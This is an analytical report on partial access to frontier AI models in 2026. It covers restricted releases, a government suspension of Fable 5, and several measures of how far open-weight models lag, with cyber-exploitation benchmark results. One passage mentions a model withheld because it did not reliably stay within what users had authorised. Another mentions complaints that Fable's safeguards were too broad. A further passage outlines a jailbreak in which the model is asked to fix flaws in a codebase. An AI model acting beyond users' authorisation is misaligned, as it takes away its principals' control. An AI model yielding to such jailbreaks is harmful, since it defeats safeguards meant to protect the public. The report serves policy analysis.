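# Working with second-best AI: what a gap behind the frontier costs in competition and security

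## What partial access to frontier models means

Many firms, states and attackers work with good AI while others have better. A small number of companies in the United States and China make the most capable general-purpose systems. Everyone else works with whatever those companies choose to sell or publish, on terms that the two governments can change. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the two countries producer states and all the others, to varying degrees, dependent states. Many dependent states are middle powers, with substantial economies but no frontier AI developer of their own.

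A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models that anyone has at a given date. A second-best model is useful but measurably weaker than the frontier models that rivals or adversaries can use. Partial access covers everything between unrestricted use of frontier models and no use of advanced AI. "Anyone" includes the developers themselves, so a model can be a frontier model before it is released. In late September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If that model improved on the version already on sale, as seems likely, even OpenAI's best-paying customers had only partial access that autumn.

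### How people reach a model

A frontier AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, which is very expensive but happens more or less once. Running the finished model takes computing power, called inference compute, every time somebody asks it something. Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and developers charge per million tokens.

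Most customers have hosted access. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send text and get text back through a chat window or an API, which lets other software call the model. The developer can refuse a request, raise the price or close the account. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* defines an open-weight model as one whose core parameters the developer publishes. Anyone may then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can take it back. But whoever downloads it has to find the compute to run it, which is a serious obstacle for the largest open models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory.

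Safeguards are measures a developer takes to limit what users can do with a model, such as training it to decline certain requests or filtering questions and answers. A jailbreak is a way round them. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unblock a wide range of abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

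Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a cheap way to catch up. It has become associated with fast followers, developers that reproduce frontier capabilities some months later at lower cost. In *Cut Off*, an essay on who will get to use frontier AI, Leicht puts fast followers such as China's DeepSeek six to nine months behind and attributes part of their success to distillation. Several of China's leading laboratories reject that account, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Whoever is right, efforts to prevent distillation also affect honest customers. Distillation requires ample access to the stronger model's outputs, so a developer that wants to stop it must check who its customers are and limit how much output they can get.

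A model's distance behind the frontier can be measured in time or in capability. The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and the weaker model reaching it. Estimates for open-weight and Chinese models in late 2026 ranged from three to nine months. The capability gap is the difference in what two models can do on the same date, measured in scores, tasks completed or the cost of matching the stronger model. If progress speeds up, a follower that stays six months behind falls further behind in capability every month.

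### Who leads at the end of 2026

The latest rankings, from the second half of November, vary by index. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model. Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter lists Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 61. Astra matches Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another composite of benchmarks. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, and Mowshowitz writes that nobody has yet released an open-weight model of Fable's class.

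Users rank the models quite differently. On Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking for 16 to 22 November with 1527 points, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, tied with two older Claude models, and Kimi K3 came 22nd with 1488. Arena's points work like chess ratings. By the usual formula, the 39-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3 means that voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time. IT之家 warns that the votes measure taste and should not be treated as a test of ability.

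OpenAI also claims that the new Astra beats Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, for a fraction of the cost. Because this is a developer's claim about its own product, it should carry less weight than the outside rankings. Those rankings indicate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together at the front and that open-weight models trail them, by a large margin on one measure and a slight one on another.

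### Five forms of partial access

People who say they lack the best AI can mean at least five different problems, and fixing one may not help with another.

The plainest form of partial access is having a weaker model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of how well it attacks computer systems. Woodward and Rogoyski report its results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model, with credit given for partial progress. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target machine run any instructions. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while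 the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

The evaluators also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full intrusion takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed just over half the steps on average (17), but finished the intrusion in only one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. However, the evaluators had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers cannot buy the versions tested. Kimi K3's overall score also rests on a single benchmark.

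A user can also get the same model as everyone else, but later. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave roughly fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more would follow. The second group gets the same model about eight weeks after the first. The early partners used this head start, the period in which some users have a capability before others obtain a comparable one, to scan their own code. Whether the delay matters depends on what else happens during it, and an organisation that nobody attacks in the meantime has perhaps lost nothing.

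Partial access can also mean getting a model with some functions withheld. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The two should be indistinguishable for most work, but they are very different for security researchers. Anthropic has acknowledged complaints from many Fable users that the model's safeguards are too broad.

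OpenAI's Astra models are a sharper example of how a model can become more capable but less useful to ordinary customers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved arbitrary code execution in 53.5 per cent of attempts in OpenAI's own test on browser vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Because of that improvement, OpenAI tightened the default limits, and it admits that the newer model is less useful than the older one even on cybersecurity tasks it permits. A buyer who read only the benchmark would have wrongly expected the newer model to be more useful for those tasks.

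Price and quantity are a fourth kind of limit. Fable 5 went on sale in June at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, twice the price of Anthropic's previous top public model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Subscriptions included it at first, though *Behold Mythos!* warned that usage credits might apply after 23 June. A programming job in which the model reads three million tokens and writes 300,000 costs $45 on Fable 5 and $22.50 on Opus 4.8. At the November prices, the same job costs $36 on Fable 5.2 and $9 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, if both models use the same number of tokens, which in practice they don't. A firm that runs ten such jobs a day can ignore the difference, but one that runs a hundred thousand may be unable to afford the frontier model even though it is allowed to use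 it.

Speed costs extra too. Anthropic charges double for a mode that generates text up to two and a half times as fast. OpenAI's $200 monthly plan includes the fastest mode only for Sol, its lighter model, while the $500 plan also includes it for Astra. Anyone who uses Fable must also let Anthropic keep the data for thirty days, which rules it out for some confidential work.

Lastly, even full access can be revoked. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its customers on the orders of the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients to disable or reroute any connection to the suspended models, to record when access stopped and which substitute they used, and to check whether a supplier might still be sending requests to a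 forbidden model without their knowledge. A company may depend on a frontier model it never bought, because a sales platform or programming tool it did buy calls the model in the background.

Providers can withdraw access only to models they host, and the best models are hosted. Users must therefore choose between the best models, which they could lose, and weaker ones that nobody can withdraw.

### The record of 2026

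Until the spring of 2026, developers usually released a new frontier model to all paying customers at about the same time. Anthropic broke with that practice in early April, when it announced Mythos Preview. The company had found that the model could discover critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own, so it chose a restricted release, in which a developer or a government limits a model to chosen users, countries or purposes. It set up Project Glasswing to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The named launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

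Every named partner was American. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that POLITICO asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about the model. The BSI had not been able to test the model. The article adds that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos Preview and published its assessment. The institute found a significant leap over earlier frontier models, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

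The Decoder argues that Britain got access and the EU did not because Europe lacked an institution that the developers regarded as a technical equal. It rejects the common suspicion that American companies are avoiding European regulation, since Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public money, and had tested at least sixteen models, including three frontier models before launch. The EU's AI Office had over 125 staff, so headcount can't be the reason, but it had struggled to fill senior posts and its pay scales put off people from industry. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the EU's AI Act, also pointed out that the Act's binding duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer that keeps a model off the market may escape them. A restricted release thus weakened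 the legal power that the EU might have used to seek access, although EU guidelines do count some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market.

OpenAI soon restricted access to a model too. Its Daybreak initiative offered GPT-5.5-cyber, reportedly close to Mythos in ability, only to a limited group. Leicht took this as proof that Anthropic's decision had not been a fluke or a marketing device. Glasswing, whose April list had been entirely American, grew on 2 June to roughly 200 organisations in more than fifteen countries. A week later Fable 5 went on sale, the first model of this class available to the general public. Anthropic had said from the start that broader release would depend on adequate safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the launch as a sign that the company now thought it had them.

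Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The directive required it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. As written, the directive did not restrict American customers, but Anthropic had no quick way of telling which users were American, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. It disabled both models worldwide that evening. Older Claude models stayed available.

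The reason for the directive is still partly unclear. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specifics, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5 by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product, no developer could release anything, and that a power to block models should rest on a transparent process set out in statute.

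This is one side's account, and the government has not published the evidence that would test it. Still, the government's worry has some merit. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model and differ only in their safeguards. If a jailbreak could remove enough of those safeguards, hundreds of millions of people would have something close to the version that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general sale. Anthropic replies that this particular jailbreak came nowhere near doing so, which may well be correct but is hard to judge from outside.

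*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that some organisations that had received the earlier Mythos Preview kept it after the shutdown, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, while the order cut off ENISA. Constantin interprets this as the export rule, not merit, determining who kept access. The directive named only the two newer models, which would explain why some organisations kept the preview of an older one, but not why ENISA was cut off.

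American organizations regained access first. By 27 June the US government had allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" companies and institutions in the United States, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI limited the preview of its next model, GPT-5.6, to American users, as AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported. Unless it was one of the Glasswing members with access, a European security firm that weekend could not use Fable 5, which nobody had, or Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which only Americans had. It still had the previous generation of hosted models and whatever open-weight models it could run. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

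The government continued to play a part in choosing users. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists of both Glasswing and Daybreak now needed official approval, under a programme named Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed. If they are right, a restriction that Anthropic had introduced in April as its own precaution had become a government decision within about three months. Leicht had predicted roughly this sequence in the weeks after the Mythos announcement. Also in July, Moonshot made Kimi K3 available online to anyone, with safeguards that did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in the British and American tests.

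The pattern was less clear by September. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early that month while warning publicly how good it was at breaking into systems. The company had paused the model a month before for triggering its safety protocols. Vetted security researchers and partners could get fuller use of OpenAI's cyber-capable models than the public could. Britain, the one European state with privileged access in April, lost it. The White House ordered American developers to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, so Anthropic restricted the UK institute's use of Claude Mythos 5.1. By 11 October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the administration had reversed the order and the institute could again test unreleased models from Anthropic,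 OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, bases this account on the *Telegraph* and the *Guardian*, so the details are second-hand. The British institute had everything that the EU was said to lack in April. Its expertise did not protect it from a decision in Washington, though it may have helped to get that decision reversed.

In November both leading companies released new models on terms that look settled. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, offers Fable 5.2 to everyone at 20 per cent below the earlier price, and organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. About a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is open to paying subscribers, also 20 per cent cheaper for developers, and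 subject to the tighter cyber limits. So at the end of 2026 anyone with the money can use a frontier model for most purposes, though the US government has shown that it can shut off that access in an evening. Use for security work depends on a developer's vetting and, if the July reports still hold, on the government's approval.

### Two views of what the gap costs

People disagree about how much this position matters. One side holds that near-frontier models are good enough, because most work consists of threshold tasks, where extra ability adds little once a model meets the required standard. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes the "incredible cost-reductions" that arrive as soon as an open-weight model can do a given job. On this view, a firm that waits some months gets the same work done for a fraction of the price, and the savings may be worth more than the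 lost time. Even in security, where the frontier looks most important, the AI-run attacks seen so far got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, and an organisation can fix those without Mythos.

The opposing view is that small leads decide the outcome of contest tasks, where success depends on being better than a rival and no fixed level of ability is enough. Leicht argues that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, so Mythos-level work may be very cheap next year, but that rivals will by then have a newer model that costs more than Mythos does now. Cheap access to last year's best model doesn't help if what counts is having the best. His claim about rising prices has had a mixed record since. Fable 5 doubled the price of its predecessor in June, but five months later both leading developers cut their prices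 by a fifth while improving the product. The core argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a defender with a cheap model still loses if the attacker's model finds a flaw that the cheap one misses.

Each side can cite a figure about Kimi K3. Arena voters would prefer the leading model's answer to Kimi K3's only slightly more than half the time. In the exploit tests, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target on none of 41 vulnerabilities, while the best closed models did so on about half. Both figures are fair, but they concern different kinds of work. That suggests the disagreement is largely about an empirical question, namely which kind makes up most of what a given firm or state does.

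Competition may not be the only reason a gap behind the frontier matters. The writer at Interconnects still pays for the most intelligent model, arguing that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Someone using a second-best model can't do those tasks yet, even if they have no rival. That loss ends once their own model becomes capable enough, but a disadvantage against a rival lasts as long as the gap does.

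People who think the size of an AI lead decides the outcome also have trouble saying how large a lead they want. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies should keep their lead in AI over autocracies "as large as possible". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none seemed to have a clear answer.

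## Measuring how far behind a model is

Published estimates of the frontier's lead in 2026 range from about two to nine months. Some of that spread is real uncertainty about the models, and the rest comes from people using "the gap" to mean different measurements.

### Four measures

To measure an open-weight model's lag in months, an analyst finds the last date on which closed models (those that customers can reach only through a developer's servers) were no better than it and counts the months since. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. At release, Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind if one counts from GPT-5, which it had passed, and five months behind if one counts from Gemini 3 Pro, which it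 had not. Epoch's method is close to counting from Gemini 3 Pro, whereas describing Kimi K2.6 as "about as good as GPT-5" implies the eight-month lag.

Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same day avoids that choice. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, and it has 159.4 points, 7.8 more than Kimi K2.6. However, few people have a sense of how big a difference one index point is.

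The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a scale with a clearer meaning. It borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed to work out from exam results how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and 200 extra points roughly triple its odds of success. GPT-5.5 scores 1260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested by May 2026, scores 800. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

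Testers can also measure the share of hard tasks that each model completes. CAISI has a benchmark, or fixed set of test problems, with 285 difficult hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of them and V4 Pro 32 per cent, though CAISI estimated the second figure from a subset of attempts. This measure is easy to understand, but the gap it shows depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, both models scored 96 per cent. The formula predicts that two unequal models will get similar scores when the tasks are so easy that both succeed or so hard that both fail, and that their scores will differ most in between.

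The last measure is the cost of reaching the same result. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares what pairs of models cost on security tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In another pair, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These are list prices, and AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so real bills may differ.

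AISI also priced a long attack on a simulated network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. A run cost about $85 on either version of Opus, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on V4 Pro. These prices are for a set number of tokens, however far the attack gets, and V4 Pro got less far with them than the other models did.

Cost comparisons are biased because they leave out every task that the weaker model can't do at any price. They also depend on which model is used for comparison. V4 Pro looks very cheap beside an older flagship model, but only somewhat cheap beside a small closed model that was on sale at the same time. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability (749 points), and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

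### What a lag leaves out

The lag is the most popular of these measures and the easiest to misread. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes the scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 17 June 2026 and picks out the 23 open-weight models that had beaten every earlier open-weight model. For each one, it gives how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score. GLM-5.2, with 51 points, was 9 points behind the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, even though its lag was only 3.4 months, counted from when GPT-5.4 reached 51.

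The 3.4-month lag measures how long open models took to close a gap they have already closed, so it would have been the same if Fable 5 had scored 52 or 80. In June 2026 nobody could measure how long they would take to close the gap that remained, because no open-weight model had yet reached 60. When the leader makes a sudden jump, the difference in scores grows at once, but the lag doesn't reflect the jump until a follower matches it.

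AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models of February, a gap of four months. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI therefore warns that its four-month figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is compatible with AISI's. It judged that the model probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

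The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It is shortest on the day an open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until another open model beats that one. AISI and yaroslavvb measure the lag at release. Epoch averages it over every day in a period, including the weeks when the best open model is aging, which better reflects what users of open models experience.

### The main estimates

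Epoch AI published its first average of the gap between open and closed models in October 2025, covering the period since January 2023. It drew one line through the best closed models over time and another through the best open ones. On average, the lines were 7 points apart vertically and 3.5 months apart horizontally, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch rounds the 3.5 months to three in its headline. The gap varied a lot and vanished for a while in the summer of 2024, when Epoch rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

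For the first five months of 2026 Epoch found an average lag of four months and an average difference of 8 points. The rise from three months to four is poor evidence of a widening gap, since the interval around the earlier estimate already included four. Epoch had also changed its method. Because the index is an estimate, Epoch redrew its collection of benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model won in at least 5 per cent of the redraws. This rule is generous, since an open model could lose 94 times in 100 and still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

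On 1 May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), gave each field equal weight and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. Late in 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests.

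AISI's range of four to seven months is for cyber work only and combines two kinds of test. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those a technically minded beginner could do to those that need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, and GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level. The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for a particular step or loses track during a long task. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

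GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained it specifically for security work and was delaying the release of its weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Barry's later analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In November Tom's Hardware described an Epoch finding of six to seven months as the gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This appears to be the cyber result, which probably shouldn't be used as a measure of general ability, especially for a model trained specifically for security work.

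The highest figure that month, "up to nine months", also comes from Tom's Hardware. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and argues that the lag could grow to nine if American developers block distillation. It doesn't explain how it arrived at nine. The figure is a conditional forecast, so it shouldn't be averaged with the measurements.

| Source | Date | Model | Basis | Lag |
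|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models, 2023–25 | General index | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the strict rule) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks; simulated networks | 4 months; just under 7 |
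| Barry | Later in 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Best Chinese models | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Chinese models | Forecast, no method given | Up to 9 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models depend heavily on how the gap is measured. In DeepSeek's own results, it matches American models about two months older. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb estimates the gap at 2.2 months. AISI found it comparable to a model five months older on short security tasks, but on the simulated network it performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier. CAISI estimates the gap at eight months.

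The choice of tasks explains much of this. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, and within seven points on two science benchmarks and a well-known programming test. It fell far behind on three others: the hacking puzzles, a set of abstract reasoning problems (46 per cent against GPT-5.5's 79), and PortBench, in which the model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language (44 against 78). DeepSeek's report did not include those three. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it can't have picked them for their results.

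Developers publish the comparisons that flatter them. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the commentator scaling01 counted the model's wins on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had reported (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Someone who saw only those results would put Kimi K3 slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time.

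Developers may also tune their models to the tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found Chinese models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Tveit Ihle thinks that the Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. Epoch cites the same pattern as a reason its own figure may be too low. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* and treats an open model's benchmark scores as a ceiling on how good it is, because he expects nearly everything else about such a model to be worse than the scores suggest.

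Tests can also overstate the gap, because testers have to set up an open model themselves and a bad setup lowers its score. CAISI guarded against this by checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published result on one science benchmark. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Still, I know of no setup error that would make a two-month gap look like eight months, and the private tests seem to be the better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work.

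Gaps measured at different times are also hard to compare because the indices change. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best closed model led the best open one by 9 points in June (60 against 51) and by 18 in November (65 against 47). The gap may well have grown, but we can't tell by how much from these scores, because Artificial Analysis probably changed its method in the meantime. scaling01 describes Kimi K3 as a noticeable jump over GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, so it would be odd if K3's successor, the best in November, were worse than GLM-5.2, as the scores suggest. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on the benchmarks Artificial Analysis added, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up.

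Epoch's index shifts in the same way. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the October 2025 table and 147.3 in the May 2026 table, while GPT-5 stayed at 150. The gap between them shrank from 5.8 points to 2.7, though neither model had changed. Epoch's figures of 7 points in 2025 and 8 points in 2026 are therefore in slightly different units.

Lastly, the estimates mostly ignore models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz's figure for GLM-5.2, four to seven months, counts from the date of public release and leaves out the Mythos class. When an open model reaches that level, its lag will be about two months longer if counted from the day Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview than if counted from the public launch of Fable 5. Epoch leaves out models with too few public results, and notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best. The public release date is the right starting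 point for a firm that competes with other paying customers, but not for a government worried about what Anthropic's partners or the developers themselves can do.

### What an average hides

All these figures average over many tasks, and an average can make two models look closer than they are on the work that matters. The British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 is the best example so far. In ExploitBench, the model receives a known vulnerability and must exploit it in stages: reach the faulty code, make the program crash, read and write memory at will, take control of what the program does next, and finally run code of its own choosing. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) show the leading models' scores only on a chart, but ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report, gives their average as 76.2 per cent, against 32 for Kimi K3.

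Going by those scores, Kimi K3 is a bit over two-fifths as good as the best. But all of its points came from the lower rungs, and it never reached the top one, as the best closed models did about half the time. For anyone who needs a working exploit, two-fifths of the score was worth nothing. (With 41 attempts, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent.)

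The same pattern appears, less strongly, in the simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, and the leading American models got about 1.7 times as far as Kimi K3. But the two strongest completed the whole intrusion six and seven times as often as Kimi K3.

A model that is nearly as good at each step can be far worse at the whole job, because small differences in reliability compound over a long chain. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing each of the 32 steps and stops at its first failure. To finish one attempt in ten, it must pass each step about 93 per cent of the time. To finish six or seven in ten, it needs about 98.7 per cent. This is only a rough picture, since real steps are not equally hard and models tend to get stuck at particular ones. Compounding also means that a small improvement at each step could raise Kimi K3's completion rate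 quickly.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 25% has roughly a one in four chance of succeeding at most once in ten tries, so Kimi K3 may be better than its single success suggests. The institutes also ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. The test network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate way in. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it a foothold. Four commercially available closed models had already completed the same network.

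### What six months is worth

To interpret a lag in months, one needs to know how fast models improve. Epoch estimates that the frontier has recently advanced 14 to 15 points a year on its index, so a model six months behind is about 7 points behind, a little less than the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that pace, Epoch's average difference of 8 points corresponds to six or seven months, which fits the strict rule's estimate of six months much better than the headline estimate of four.

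The measured pace of progress depends on the starting model. In Epoch's table of May 2026, scores rose by 15 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Starting from o3, which came out only seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate is 12 points a year, or 6 points in six months.

A lag in months can also be converted into a difference in the length of tasks a model can do. METR, an American research organisation, times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every D months, a model L months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/D). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's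 *When AI builds itself*, both from mid-2026, give about four months.

| Lag | Points on Epoch's index | Factor if length doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 months | About 7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 9 months | About 11 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8.4 |

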